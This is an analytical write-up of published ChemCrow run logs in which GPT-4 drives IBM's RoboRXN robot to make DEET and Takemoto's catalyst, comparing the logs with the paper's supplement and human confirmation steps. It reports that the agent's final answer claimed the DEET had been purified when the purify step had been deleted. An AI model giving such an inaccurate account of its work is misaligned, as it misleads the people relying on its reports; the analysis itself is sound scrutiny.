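RXN for Chemistry still appears to be in operation. It was free at launch, but its current product page, *An AI lab partner for chemical synthesis*, offers a free trial and paid plans for individuals and teams. Subscribers can get an API key, and the documentation still lists a tutorial on planning and executing a synthesis.

It is unclear whether RoboRXN itself still runs. The product page does not mention it, but it advertises converting chemical recipes into instructions for "autonomous lab hardware", which could mean the customer's own equipment. A subscriber can probably still get a predicted procedure for DEET, but may not be able to have IBM's robot carry it out.

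## The DEET run log: one automatic correction and one confirmation

Only one of the two published robot logs, the one for DEET, continues to the end of a synthesis. ur-whitelab published it as a notebook with three code cells, which load the tools, state the request and start ChemCrow. The numbers beside the cells indicate that someone ran each cell once, in order, in a new Python session, so there were no earlier attempts in that session, though there may have been some in others.

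A person supplied two pieces of text: the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent" and, just before the robot started, the word "yes".

### From a request to a plan

The request didn't specify a molecule, and GPT-4 chose DEET after a single web search, without looking for alternatives. It then passed DEET's SMILES string to the planning tool, which obtained 16 routes from RXN for Chemistry.

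The tool then printed "Selecting route..." and continued with one of the 16 routes. The log does not include the other 15 or the reason for the choice. The platform gives each route a confidence score, as the RXN for Chemistry tutorial shows, so the tool may have taken the route with the highest score. It may instead have taken the first route, as IBM's example code for its Python package does. The choice probably mattered little for a target as simple as DEET, but for a harder one it would be an important chemical decision.

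The planning tool returned six steps in English. According to the October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues added a language model here to turn the platform's machine-readable actions into prose. The table compares the six steps with the actions in the robot's later status reports.

| Step in the printed plan | Action in the status reports |
|---|---|
| Add 0.5 mmol of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride | Add |
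| Add 0.3 ml of diethylamine, dropwise | Add |
| Stir at 25 °C for 24 hours | Stir |
| Concentrate (evaporate the volatile liquids) | Concentrate |
| Purify, with a note that the robot has no instruction for this | none |
| Store the product | Store |

The plan's heading specifies 500 mg of product, but 0.5 mmol of the acid chloride can give at most 0.5 mmol of DEET, or about 96 mg. The aspirin plan had the same kind of mismatch. The acid chloride figure is more likely to be the mistake, because 0.3 ml of diethylamine is about 2.9 mmol, close to the 2.6 mmol in 500 mg of DEET.

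A wrong unit could explain both plans, though this is only a guess. If the DEET plan should have called for 0.5 g of the acid chloride, that would be 3.2 mmol, the amount in the laboratory procedure in Bran and colleagues' supplement. If the 0.6 mmol in the aspirin plan should have been 0.6 g, the plan could yield 500 mg of aspirin.

The printed plan also has no solvent. Chemists normally dilute an acid chloride before combining it with an amine, because the reaction gives off heat and forms a solid salt. The plan would put less than half a millilitre of liquid into a 100 ml reactor, which could hardly stir it. In the preprint, Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" as a typical reason the robot can't run a procedure, yet the log shows no solvent correction. Either the robot's version of the procedure differed from the printed one, or the platform's check missed the problem.

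### The second plan

The robot's version may well have differed, because ChemCrow did not send it the printed plan. After an explosives check, GPT-4 called RXNExecute, the tool that launches the robot, and gave it only the SMILES of DEET. The tool selected a route again and requested a new procedure from the platform. The log contains a new identifier for this procedure but not its text.

The tool probably reused the 16 routes from the first search, since the messages about submitting a search and obtaining routes appear only once. It may also have selected the same route. Apart from Purify, the status reports list the same types of action in the same order as the printed plan, so the two procedures were probably similar. But the reports omit the substances, the amounts and whether the robot added anything dropwise.

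The printed plan is therefore good evidence of what GPT-4 and the user received, but weaker evidence of what the robot received.

### The deleted Purify step

RXNExecute fetched the new actions and printed one correction: "Remove the 'purify' action from the list of actions." It submitted the shortened list, fetched it again, found nothing more to correct and went on to the launch confirmation. The log omits the platform's message about the second plan, but the note in the first plan makes the reason for the removal clear.

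In the preprint, Bran and colleagues call this part of the tool ActionCleaner and list "invalid purify action" as another typical problem. They say ActionCleaner needs no human intervention, and that was true in the DEET session, where nobody typed anything between the request and the launch confirmation.

The ChemCrow paper's example of a repair is increasing the amount of solvent. Within reason, extra solvent changes how the robot carries out a reaction but not what the chemist is trying to achieve. Deleting the Purify step is different, because it gets the procedure past the check only by dropping one of the chemist's aims.

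If the robot ran only the five remaining actions, it probably stored a crude mixture of DEET and a salt. When diethylamine displaces the chlorine of the acid chloride, the reaction releases hydrogen chloride, which binds to another molecule of diethylamine and forms the salt. The Concentrate step can evaporate leftover amine, but not the salt.

Still, deleting the purification step was reasonable, and the RXN for Chemistry tutorial does the same. A person could purify the product later, and the developers mainly needed to show that DEET had formed, which a mass measurement of a crude sample can do. Anyone who wanted to use the repellent on their skin would need to know that it still had to be purified.

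### The mistaken final answer

ChemCrow's final answer left that out. GPT-4 wrote that the mixture was stirred for 24 hours, "concentrated, and purified to obtain DEET", although the robot had not purified anything.

The mistake probably arose because the message about removing Purify went to the screen but apparently not to GPT-4. The Observation GPT-4 received from RXNExecute was only "Synthesis procedure completed!", so it described the run from the only procedure it had, the one from the planning tool. Its answer also repeats the 0.5 mmol of acid chloride and the dropwise addition, neither of which the log confirms for the robot's version.

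But the first plan did include a note that the robot had no instruction for Purify. GPT-4 ignored it, as it did in several of the planning tasks. A more careful model might have told the user that it was unclear whether the purification had taken place. The simpler remedy would be for the tool to return the final action sequence with the success message, so that GPT-4 could describe the procedure that actually ran.

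The user could know more about this than GPT-4 did, because the deletion appeared on the screen before the launch confirmation. Anyone who skipped to the final answer would have believed that the robot had made purified DEET, but a user who followed the output closely could tell that this was wrong.

### What the person who typed "yes" could see

The tool printed "The reaction is ready to launch. Confirm?" and offered a choice of yes or no. By then it had printed the first plan, the message about removing Purify and some progress messages, but not the corrected action sequence. The five actions in that sequence first appear in the status reports after the "yes", and only by name.

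The user could have removed Purify from the first plan and assumed that the rest was unchanged. That would have given the right types of action, but the user could not have checked any quantities against the robot's version. Anyone who noticed that 0.5 mmol of starting material cannot give 500 mg of product could not tell from the notebook alone whether the robot was about to use the same figure.

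RXNExecute had just fetched the sequence from the platform and could easily have printed every action in it, as IBM's example code does before starting a synthesis.

The notebook stores the "yes" as typed input, which is good evidence that a person answered, but it does not record who answered or when. Its metadata lists the Python version and the environment name, "linuslingo", but no user, so the answer could have come from an experienced chemist or from a programmer who knew little about acid chlorides.

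### Whether someone checked the plan elsewhere

The user may have had more information than the notebook contains. RXN for Chemistry also has a web interface, and its tutorial *Plan a Synthesis* explains how to examine a procedure there. The interface displays the synthesis as a tree, and clicking "Inspect" opens the details of each reaction, with one tab for the reaction settings and another for the platform's database entries on the reagents. A chemist could have used these pages to check for a missing solvent or a wrong amount.

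ChemCrow created its plans through the API, but they were probably also visible in the web interface. Vaucher, Manica and colleagues (2023) noted in a March conference talk, *Increasing the adoption of machine learning technologies by chemists*, that the API uses the same endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests) as the web interface, so both lead to the same service. According to RXN for Chemistry's *Introduction*, users can also save synthesis plans in a project and share it with colleagues. One person could therefore have checked the plan in a browser while another waited at the notebook to type "yes".

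There is no direct evidence that anyone did this. The tutorial is undated and covers simulated syntheses, so the pages for a robot run in 2023 may have looked different. The log also does not record how long the user took to answer, so it is unclear whether anyone had time to read the plan.

On the talk's slide about future work, Vaucher and colleagues listed "Steering synthesis robot from the API". Starting the robot from a program was thus still a plan, or at least not yet routine, shortly before the ChemCrow runs. People tend to watch new connections between software and laboratory equipment closely, so IBM staff probably supervised the runs to some extent. This evidence is weak and indirect, and we can infer little from it about how closely anyone read the DEET procedure.

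IBM may still have better records. The RXN for Chemistry tutorial shows an icon that displays the owner and date of a simulated reaction. If the platform kept the same information for robot runs, IBM could identify the account used for the DEET synthesis, though not necessarily the person who typed "yes". The IBM package also has a command that retrieves all the actions of a synthesis by its identifier, so the developers or IBM might be able to recover the corrected sequence if the platform has not deleted it.

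### What the status reports can prove

After the "yes", the tool printed "Initializing synthesis in RoboRXN" and then two status reports. In the first, both Add actions were done and Stir was 27% complete; by the second, Stir had reached 69%. Concentrate and Store were waiting both times. The next line is "DONE", followed by the success message to GPT-4.

These lines are good evidence that the platform accepted the five-action sequence and worked through it in order. In the DEET session, ReactionExecute returned its success message only after the platform had reported progress and the tool had printed "DONE", although Bran and colleagues say it returns the message once it has launched the synthesis.

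The reports have no clock times, but their percentages allow a rough estimate of the interval between them. If the percentages measure elapsed time and the robot stirred for 24 hours, the first report came after about six and a half hours and the second about ten hours later, which would be an oddly long gap between checks on a robot. If the stirring lasted 60 minutes, as in the laboratory procedure in the supplement, the reports would be about 25 minutes apart, which is more plausible. A simulator running at high speed could also have produced the reports.

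The estimate is therefore a reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that the robot's version had the 24-hour stirring step from the printed plan. The tool may have skipped some reports, or someone may have removed them from the notebook.

"DONE" means the platform recorded the actions as complete. The log contains no measurement of the product, so it can't show whether the reactor held DEET, how much there was, or how pure it was.

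### When the run took place

The log has no date, but the identifiers of its two plans may encode one. Each identifier has 24 hexadecimal digits (base 16, with the letters a to f standing for 10 to 15). The first is `64676bd0b5d804001f058a87` and the second is `64676c5cb5d804001f058adb`.

These look like identifiers from MongoDB, a widely used database program. MongoDB's specification *BSON ObjectID* divides such an identifier into three parts. The first eight digits give the number of seconds since the start of 1970 UTC. The next ten are a random value that is the same for every identifier created by one process on one machine. The last six are a counter that goes up by one for each new identifier.

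| Part | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time | `64676bd0` = 19 May 2023, 12:30:08 UTC | `64676c5c` = 19 May 2023, 12:32:28 UTC |
| Random value | `b5d804001f` | `b5d804001f` |
| Counter | `058a87` | `058adb`, which is 84 higher |

On this reading, the platform created the second plan 140 seconds after the first, on a Friday afternoon in Switzerland. The date is an inference, because IBM does not appear to have documented its identifier format, but the evidence for it is strong. The middle parts of the two identifiers match and the counter rises, as expected if one process created both. An example identifier in IBM's documentation also decodes to a plausible date, 23 March 2020.

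The date also fits the paper's history. The preprint that first reported the robot syntheses predates the fourth version, from June 2023, and cites IBM's RoboRXN page as accessed on 12 May, a week before this session. If the log is from the DEET synthesis reported there, that preprint must date from after 19 May.

The identifiers show when the two plans were created, but not when the user answered "yes". The robot cannot have started this synthesis before 12:32:28 UTC, but the user could have answered seconds after that or much later. If the robot did stir for 24 hours, it was still running on Saturday afternoon.

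## The Takemoto catalyst run log: a person supplies the missing rule

In the DEET session, the procedure passed the robot's check after the language model deleted just one step. In the session for Takemoto's catalyst, the robot did not recognise an ingredient, and the correction loop stopped until the user explained what to do.

### From the request to the robot tool

In ur-whitelab's notebook, the user gave ChemCrow the catalyst's common name and full systematic name and asked it to execute the synthesis. GPT-4 therefore did not have to choose a molecule. It converted the systematic name into SMILES and then called "Execute synthesis", the tool that launches the robot. It called no other tools and did not run a hazard check.

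GPT-4 also skipped the planning tool, which had returned a procedure in English in the DEET session. This may be because the user asked ChemCrow to "plan and execute" the synthesis of a repellent but only to "execute" this one. The launch tool obtains its own procedure from the platform, so the synthesis could still go ahead, but the notebook never displayed a readable version of the procedure.

The launch tool got 30 routes from RXN for Chemistry and selected one, without printing the route or the reason for the choice. Later messages mention the diamine and the isothiocyanate, so the tool very probably chose the one-step route that joins them.

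The robot run probably started from 0.3 mmol of the diamine, 0.2 ml of THF and 0.5 mmol of the isothiocyanate. This is an inference from a separate session, recorded in another of ur-whitelab's notebooks, in which the user asked ChemCrow only to plan a synthesis of the same molecule. The platform again found 30 routes, and the planning tool printed a procedure with those amounts.

The two procedures may not have been identical. The printed plan includes a Purify step, which the robot could not perform, but the robot log shows no correction for it. Either the robot's version lacked that step, or the launch tool handled it without printing a message.

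### The unrecognised diamine

After fetching the actions, the launch tool printed "User action required" and reported that the robot did not recognise trans-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine, the amine that forms one half of the catalyst. The tool then waited for the user to type something.

This prompt came from inside the launch tool, so GPT-4 did not use the separate Human tool to ask for help. The explanation starts with "External action needed", which reads like the output of the language model in the correction loop. The developers may have instructed that model to propose a correction or ask for outside help.

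The model was right to ask, because it could not look up what the laboratory had in its bottles. If it had instead replaced the diamine with a similar amine that the robot recognised, the procedure might have passed the check and produced the wrong compound.

The user replied with a general rule that if the robot did not have an ingredient, the model should write "(THF)" after the ingredient's name and change the unit to millilitres. The reply does not mention the diamine, so the user probably expected the same problem with other ingredients or had seen it before.

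The procedure called for the pure diamine. Renaming the ingredient probably worked because the robot had the diamine as a stock solution under a different name. The example Add action in IBM's documentation has no field for an ingredient's concentration or solvent, but the ingredient's name can include the solvent.

IBM's documentation for the Python package does not explain this way of naming solutions, and the user could not have worked it out from general chemistry knowledge. They must have learned it from the platform's list of ingredients, earlier attempts or someone who worked with the robot.

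### How the model applied the rule

The launch tool fetched the action sequence six times before it asked for permission to start. The table shows what followed each fetch.

| Fetch | What the launch tool printed | New actions submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for help with the diamine | no |
| 2 | Rename the diamine as a THF solution and change its unit to ml | no |
| 3 | The same correction again | yes |
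| 4 | Rename the isothiocyanate as a THF solution and change its unit to ml | yes |
| 5 | Increase the THF to at least 15 ml | yes |
| 6 | No correction | yes |

The correction for the diamine was apparently repeated because the first attempt failed. The tool reported no submission after the second fetch, perhaps because the model had returned an action list that the program could not read. The second attempt seems to have worked, since the diamine is not mentioned again.

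The model then applied the rule to the isothiocyanate without asking the user, so the tool must have kept the user's reply and included it in the model's later instructions. The user did not have to answer the same question twice, but also did not get a separate chance to consider whether the rule suited the second ingredient.

The loop dealt with one problem at a time, although the isothiocyanate was presumably missing from the robot's list from the start. The platform may report only the first error it finds, or the model may have had instructions to fix only one error per round.

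### From millimoles to millilitres

The user's rule changes the unit and leaves the number alone. If the procedure called for 0.3 mmol of the diamine, the robot would instead add 0.3 ml of the diamine solution. Whether this is the same amount depends on the concentration:

amount in mmol = volume in ml × concentration in M

The rule works at exactly 1 M, where 0.3 ml contains 0.3 mmol. At 0.5 M, the same volume contains 0.15 mmol, half the intended amount.

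| Concentration of the stock solutions | Diamine in 0.3 ml | Isothiocyanate in 0.5 ml |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 M | 0.15 mmol | 0.25 mmol |
| 1 M | 0.3 mmol | 0.5 mmol |
| 2 M | 0.6 mmol | 1.0 mmol |

If both solutions had the same wrong concentration, the ratio between the ingredients would stay the same, and the robot would make more or less of the catalyst. A mismatch between the two would be worse, because the diamine and the isothiocyanate react one to one. With the diamine at 1 M and the isothiocyanate at 0.5 M, the reactor would hold 0.3 mmol of diamine but only 0.25 mmol of isothiocyanate. Some diamine would be left over, and the product would need more purification.

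The user did not mention a concentration, and the model did not prompt for one. In the laboratory procedure, Bran and colleagues list 0.3 ml and 0.5 ml of the two solutions, both 1 M in THF. These figures are consistent with the model having kept the numbers from the planned procedure and changed only the units.

The rule therefore depended on how the laboratory stocked its reagents. Someone had to dissolve the diamine and the isothiocyanate in THF at the right concentration, load the bottles, and probably enter the solutions in the platform under names that matched the rule. The log contains none of this work. A mistake in the preparation could have spoiled the synthesis even though every action passed the check.

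The rule also worked only for certain ingredients, despite its general wording. For DEET, the laboratory had the acid chloride in dichloromethane, so adding "(THF)" would have named the wrong solution. For Ricci's catalyst, the amine was a solid in a glass ampule. If a procedure gave an amount in milligrams, changing the unit to millilitres would make no sense at any ordinary concentration. The user presumably had only the Takemoto synthesis in mind, where the planned solvent was already THF.

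### Whether the original unit was right

The calculation also assumes that the platform's procedure gave the amounts in millimoles. There is some reason to doubt this, because the printed plan for Takemoto's catalyst, like those for DEET and aspirin, lists 500 mg of product but far too little starting material to make it. The 0.3 mmol of diamine could yield at most about 124 mg.

Reading the numbers as grams would remove the mismatch, as it would in the other two plans. The reaction would then use about 2.1 mmol of the diamine (0.3 g) and about 1.8 mmol of the isothiocyanate (0.5 g), which could give 500 mg of the catalyst at a yield of roughly 66%. These molar amounts are also nearly equal, as chemists would expect for two ingredients that combine one to one, whereas the printed amounts include two-thirds more isothiocyanate than the reaction needs.

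This is only a guess, because the robot log does not show the original quantities. If it is right, the user's rule cut the diamine to about a seventh of the intended amount and the isothiocyanate to a little over a quarter, even if the solutions were 1 M. The robot could still have made the catalyst, but on a smaller scale and with a different ratio of ingredients. Platform validation would not necessarily have caught the change, because the robot can dispense 0.3 ml of a solution whether or not that is the amount the chemist intended.

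A single printout of the action sequence before and after the correction would settle the question.

### Why the solvent was easier to fix

The model raised the THF volume to at least 15 ml without human help. It could hardly have derived this minimum from general chemistry, so the platform's message probably included the figure. In that case, the model only had to find the solvent in the action list and change its volume.

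The Purify error in the DEET session was similar, since deleting the step was the obvious fix. For the diamine, the message identified the problem but apparently did not include the name of a suitable solution. These few examples suggest that the correction loop could work without a person when the platform's message contained or clearly implied the answer, but needed one when the answer depended on what was in the laboratory.

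The developers could have reduced this need by giving the model access to the robot's list of stock solutions and their concentrations. The model could then have found the diamine solution and calculated the volume itself. Someone would still have had to prepare the solution and record its concentration correctly.

The solvent correction could also slow the reaction. In the printed plan, the ingredients and the 0.2 ml of THF together come to well under half a millilitre. Raising the volume to 15 ml makes the ingredients at least 30 times more dilute. A simple reaction between two dissolved substances would then take about 30 times as long to reach the same degree of completion. A fast reaction stirred for a day could still finish, but the robot might stop a slow one long before much product had formed. There is no sign in the log that the model checked whether to extend the stirring time.

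### Whether the loop removed the need for a person

The Takemoto log both supports and undermines the claim by Bran and colleagues that the correction loop removes the need for human intervention.

On its own, the model did fix both errors that the paper describes as typical: too little solvent in the Takemoto session and an invalid Purify action in the DEET session. The published logs support the claim if it is about errors of this kind.

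But Bran and colleagues' claim covers more than those errors. They describe a loop that continues until the whole procedure is valid, and for Takemoto's catalyst, reaching a valid procedure took a person's help. The developers had built a prompt for such cases into the tool, so they knew the model would sometimes need help.

The broader claim is therefore too general, at least for the version of ChemCrow in this log. A later version may have needed less help. The tool and program names in the logs suggest that the Takemoto session probably came before the DEET session of 19 May 2023. The name converter is "Name2SMILES" in both the DEET log and the planning log for Takemoto's catalyst. The identifier of that plan decodes to 5 June 2023 by the method used for DEET. In the Takemoto robot log, the converter has the longer name "Get SMILES of molecule", and the program that runs the agent has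 a plainer name. An earlier date also fits better than a later one because the preprint of May or June already reported the catalyst.

This order is uncertain, because the developers could have used two builds in parallel. If the order is right, they may have added the user's rule to the model's standing instructions after this session, and the paper's claim may describe the improved tool. Neither log confirms this. The DEET log contains no message about an unrecognised ingredient, so it does not show how a later build would have handled one.

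ChemCrow still needed its user, but it saved them a good deal of tedious editing. In the RXN for Chemistry tutorial, the user repairs a procedure by writing code that refers to each action by its position in the list. In the Takemoto session, the user typed one sentence, and the model found the affected ingredients and edited them.

### Supplying information and approving a plan

The user typed two replies in this session. The first gave the renaming rule, a fact about the laboratory that the software lacked. The second, a later "yes" to the launch, was the only one that gave permission.

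An organic chemist could have judged the reaction sound without knowing how the platform named its solutions, so the rule is good evidence that the user had some knowledge of this particular setup. That is more than the DEET log shows about its user. The rule is much weaker evidence that anyone had reviewed the chemistry, because a technician who looked after the robot's bottles could have typed it without knowing whether the reaction would work.

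The user typed the rule before the model changed the isothiocyanate or the solvent, so the reply cannot have been an approval of the final procedure.

The user said "yes" after all the corrections, but with less information than in the DEET session. The notebook shows no procedure before the launch confirmation. The user could see that the diamine and the isothiocyanate were now THF solutions measured in millilitres, and that there would be at least 15 ml of solvent. The messages do not include the volumes of the two solutions, so someone reading only the notebook could not have noticed a wrong quantity of either reactant. They also omit the order of addition, the temperature and the stirring time.

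The log does not record whether anyone checked the resulting procedure. The user may have examined it on IBM's website or discussed it with a colleague, and they had a reason to, because they had just told the model to replace one unit with another for the diamine. The log also doesn't identify the user, so different people may have typed the rule and the "yes".

Whoever prepared the solutions also had to choose the correct mirror-image form of the diamine. The request specifies the (1R,2R) form of the catalyst, and the SMILES preserves that choice, but the platform's name for the diamine includes only "trans", which fits both mirror images. If the bottle contained a mixture of the two, the robot would make a mixture too, and the catalyst would lose its ability to favour one form of a product. Platform validation could match the name to a bottle without establishing which form it held, and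 the mass measurement in the laboratory report cannot tell mirror images apart. A person choosing the reagent could easily have got it right, but neither the rule nor the "yes" shows that someone checked.

### Where the log ends

After the "yes", the launch tool printed "Initializing synthesis in RoboRXN", and the log stops there. It has no status reports, no success message and no final answer from GPT-4.

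Someone probably saved the notebook while the cell that ran ChemCrow was still running. Jupyter, the software that produces these notebooks, normally numbers a cell when it finishes running. The first two cells are numbered 1 and 2, but the ChemCrow cell has output and no number. A lost connection to the program could also have left the cell unnumbered.

Although the log is unfinished, there is good reason to think that the robot made Takemoto's catalyst, because the laboratory report includes a measured mass that fits it. But the notebook contains no plan or synthesis identifier, which makes it harder to link this session to the measured sample. The developers may have launched the synthesis more than once and measured the product of another run.

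## The laboratory procedures compared with the logs

Neither robot log contains a measurement of the product. Bran and colleagues describe the synthesis of each compound in Appendix A of the supplement, which is the main evidence of what went into the reactor and what came out. They wrote these descriptions themselves, and the journal published them unedited. The descriptions include no dates or synthesis identifiers.

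| | DEET | Schreiner's catalyst | Takemoto's catalyst | Ricci's catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amine | 0.3 ml diethylamine | 0.3 ml aniline solution (1 M in THF) | 0.3 ml diamine solution (1 M in THF) | 223.8 mg solid aminoindanol |
| Partner | 3.2 ml acid chloride solution (1 M in dichloromethane) | 0.4 ml isothiocyanate solution (1 M in THF) | 0.5 ml isothiocyanate solution (1 M in THF) | 1.5 ml isothiocyanate solution (1 M in THF) |
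| Extra solvent | 15 ml dichloromethane | 14.3 ml THF | 14.7 ml THF | 15 ml THF |
| Stirring | 60 minutes at 25 °C | 1 hour at 60 °C | 24 hours at 25 °C | 24 hours at 25 °C |
| Work-up | extraction with 15 ml water and 10 ml dichloromethane | none | none | none |
| Analysis | LC-MS, sample diluted 100 times | LC-MS, sample diluted 10 times | LC-MS, sample diluted 10 times | LC-MS, sample diluted 10 times |

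### Errors in the stated amounts

The supplement also lists the amount of each reactant in millimoles. Five of the eight figures disagree with the volumes beside them.

| Compound | Reactant | Stated amount | Amount from volume or weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | diethylamine | 4.1 mmol | 2.9 mmol |
| DEET | acid chloride | 3.2 mmol | 3.2 mmol |
| Schreiner's catalyst | aniline | 3 mmol | 0.3 mmol |
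| Schreiner's catalyst | isothiocyanate | 4 mmol | 0.4 mmol |
| Takemoto's catalyst | diamine | 3 mmol | 0.3 mmol |
| Takemoto's catalyst | isothiocyanate | 5 mmol | 0.5 mmol |
| Ricci's catalyst | aminoindanol | 1.5 mmol | 1.5 mmol |
| Ricci's catalyst | isothiocyanate | 1.5 mmol | 1.5 mmol |

Four of the amounts are ten times too high, most likely because someone misplaced a decimal point. The volumes are probably right, because the three for Schreiner's catalyst add up to exactly 15 ml (0.4 + 0.3 + 14.3). The concentration can't be the mistake either, because 4 mmol in 0.4 ml would require a 10 M isothiocyanate solution, and even the undiluted liquid is only about 5.5 M.

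The error in the diethylamine figure has a different cause. Diethylamine weighs about 0.7 g per millilitre, so 0.3 ml contains 2.9 mmol, while 4.1 mmol is the amount in 0.3 g. Whoever calculated the figure seems to have read the procedure's 0.3 ml as 0.3 g.

These are probably errors in the write-up, not in what the robot did. The supplement's procedure for the chromophore, which chemists made in ordinary flasks, contains a similar error. It lists 123 mg of sodium carbonate as 1.63 mmol, but that mass is 1.16 mmol. Still, a chemist who repeated the Takemoto synthesis from the stated millimoles would use ten times too much of both reactants. With the amounts calculated from the volumes, the reactor could have produced at most about 150 mg of Schreiner's catalyst and slightly less of Takemoto's.

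### Takemoto's catalyst: a close match

The laboratory procedure for Takemoto's catalyst fits the logs well. Both reactants are THF solutions, as the user's renaming rule required, and their volumes have the same numbers as in ur-whitelab's separate planning log. The order of addition, the temperature and the 24 hours of stirring also match that plan. The reactor held 15.5 ml of liquid, which is consistent with the solvent correction in the robot log.

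The laboratory procedure differs from the log in two small ways. The correction required at least 15 ml of THF, but the procedure adds 14.7 ml. The 0.3 ml difference equals the volume of the diamine solution, so the model or a person may have counted that solution towards the minimum. The plan also has a Concentrate step, whereas the supplement describes a sample taken straight from the reaction mixture. The robot may have concentrated the rest of the mixture afterwards, or someone may have dropped the step.

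Given the match, the log and the supplement probably describe the same synthesis, or two runs of nearly the same procedure. If so, the rule the user typed determined how much of each reactant the robot added.

### DEET: two different procedures

For DEET, the log and the supplement give the same two reactants, volume of diethylamine and temperature, but differ on most other details. The log's column below combines the printed plan with the robot's status reports because the log omits the amounts the robot received.

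| | DEET log | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Acid chloride | 0.5 mmol, added first | 3.2 mmol, added last |
| Diethylamine | 0.3 ml, added second and dropwise | 0.3 ml, added first |
| Dichloromethane | none | 15 ml, plus the solvent in the acid chloride solution |
| Stirring | 24 hours | 60 minutes |
| After stirring | Concentrate, Store | extraction with water and dichloromethane |

The robot probably ran the procedure in the printed plan, although the launch tool requested a second procedure from the platform and may have received a different one. ChemCrow received the same steps and amounts for DEET in a planning session two weeks later, which the plan's identifier dates to 2 June 2023. If the platform gave the same procedure two weeks apart, it probably also did so within 140 seconds.

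Even without the printed plan, the status reports conflict with the supplement. They list two Add actions, while the laboratory procedure adds three liquids: diethylamine, dichloromethane and the acid chloride solution. They also list a Concentrate action that the supplement does not mention, and they list no extraction.

The two procedures nevertheless seem to share an origin. The plan lists 0.5 for the acid chloride and 0.3 for diethylamine. If these numbers are in grams, they correspond to 3.2 mmol and 4.1 mmol, exactly the amounts stated in the supplement. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They support the earlier guess that the planning tool printed the wrong unit, and suggest that the laboratory procedure also began as a prediction from IBM's platform.

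Someone or something then changed the procedure considerably. The acid chloride became 3.2 ml of a 1 M solution, which is the correct conversion from 0.5 g, whereas in the Takemoto session the rule kept the number and changed only the unit. GPT-4 probably did not convert the acid chloride amount unaided. In the June planning session, it calculated that 100 g of DEET would need 52.35 g of the acid chloride, when the correct minimum is about 81 g.

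The other changes make chemical sense. The solvent makes up for the lack of liquid in the printed plan, and the water removes the diethylamine salt. An experienced chemist might well have made these changes, but IBM's models were trained on chemists' procedures and could also have predicted some of them.

### Possible explanations for the mismatch

The developers may have made DEET more than once and described a different run from the logged one in the supplement, which would explain all the differences. The logged plan has so little liquid that they would have had good reason to try again with a solvent. The repository contains no log of a second DEET run, but it also lacks logs for two of the other three compounds.

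Alternatively, IBM staff or the authors may have edited the procedure later. An operator could have added dichloromethane during the run, then extracted the mixture by hand after the robot had stored it. The authors could also have written the supplement from laboratory notes that recorded such changes. An edit to the amounts before the launch would not fully explain the difference, because the status reports after the launch still show two additions and a Concentrate step.

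The logged run may also have been a simulation, which would not need enough liquid to stir. If so, the measured DEET came from a physical run that the developers did not log, or whose log they did not publish.

It is unclear from the record which of these explanations is true, and more than one could be. The progress percentages in the log fit an hour of stirring better than a day, which slightly favours a link with the laboratory procedure, but they don't explain why the list of actions is different.

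The extraction itself does not prove that a person took over. In ur-whitelab's planning logs for paracetamol and aspirin, the procedures include extraction and washing steps, and these lack the warning that the planning tool regularly attached to Purify steps, so RoboRXN could probably carry out an extraction if the action sequence included one.

If the mismatch means that the supplement describes a separate run, the human "yes" in the DEET log did not launch the synthesis that produced the measured sample. Someone may have confirmed the separate run in the same way or reviewed it much more closely.

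### The missing logs for Schreiner's and Ricci's catalysts

Two of ur-whitelab's notebooks for general test tasks do not fill the gap, because neither involves the robot. In one, the user asked for a new organocatalyst to help convert carbon dioxide. GPT-4 searched the literature, chose phenol as a starting point, and had a tool modify it. It proposed the modified molecule after a patent check returned "Novel". The molecule is not a thiourea, and ChemCrow did not plan a synthesis for it.

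In the other notebook, the user asked ChemCrow to plan the synthesis of Ricci's catalyst. The planning tool found 21 routes and returned a one-step procedure. GPT-4 repeated this procedure in its final answer and did not call the launch tool, so there was no correction loop or launch confirmation.

The session for Schreiner's catalyst may have started with the request that Bran and colleagues quote in the article, to find and make a thiourea that accelerates the Diels-Alder reaction. Chemists know Schreiner's catalyst for this use, and the planning requests for the other two catalysts, like the robot request for Takemoto's, named the compound. If this inference is right, the missing log would show how ChemCrow chose the catalyst as well as how it corrected the procedure.

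The laboratory procedures contain some clues about the corrections. In all three thiourea syntheses, the added THF brings the liquid in the reactor to exactly 15 ml.

| Catalyst | Liquid already in the reactor | THF added | Total after adding THF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiner's | 0.7 ml | 14.3 ml | 15.0 ml |
| Takemoto's | 0.3 ml | 14.7 ml | 15.0 ml |
| Ricci's | none (solid amine) | 15 ml | 15.0 ml |

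The Takemoto log contains a correction to this minimum, so the other two runs probably needed one too. It is unknown whether the language model or a person made the correction.

The synthesis of Schreiner's catalyst probably needed the renaming rule too. Its two reactants are also 1 M solutions in THF, with volumes of 0.3 ml and 0.4 ml. If these figures were grams, they would correspond to about 1.3 mmol and 1.5 mmol, sensible amounts for the 500 mg of product that the platform's plans normally specify. The numbers therefore appear to come from the platform, with the unit changed to millilitres as in the Takemoto session. A user may have typed the rule again, or the developers may have built it into the tool by then.

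The synthesis of Ricci's catalyst must have departed from the rule, which would have turned the amine into a THF solution, because the laboratory used the amine as a solid. The amounts also differ from the planning log, which lists 0.3 mmol of the amine and 0.4 mmol of the isothiocyanate in 0.2 ml of THF. The laboratory procedure uses 1.5 mmol of each, since the reaction requires equal amounts. The isothiocyanate again matches the plan's number if that number is read as grams, since 0.4 g is about 1.5 mmol, but 0.3 g of the amine would be 2 mmol. Someone may have reduced the amine to match the isothiocyanate. The plan's identifier dates it to 5 June 2023, possibly after the robot run, so the robot may have received another version.

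### Work that people had to do

The laboratory procedures use at least four stock solutions: the acid chloride in dichloromethane, and the isothiocyanate, the aniline and the diamine in THF. One bottle of the isothiocyanate solution could have supplied all three thiourea syntheses. Someone had to prepare each solution and connect the bottle to the robot. Automated equipment might have helped, but the supplement does not describe any for this.

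As in the Takemoto session, a wrong concentration would have changed the amounts in the reactor even if the action sequence was correct.

For Ricci's catalyst, someone also had to put the solid amine into the glass ampule, which later broke under pressure in the reactor. This let a machine that mostly handles liquids use a solid without anyone opening the reactor during the run. But it also fixed the amount of amine beforehand, so changing it would require a new ampule, whereas a language model could change the volume of isothiocyanate in the action sequence at any time before launch.

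The stated weight of 223.8 mg is exactly the calculated weight of 1.5 mmol, so it may be the target rather than the balance reading, which would usually differ slightly from it.

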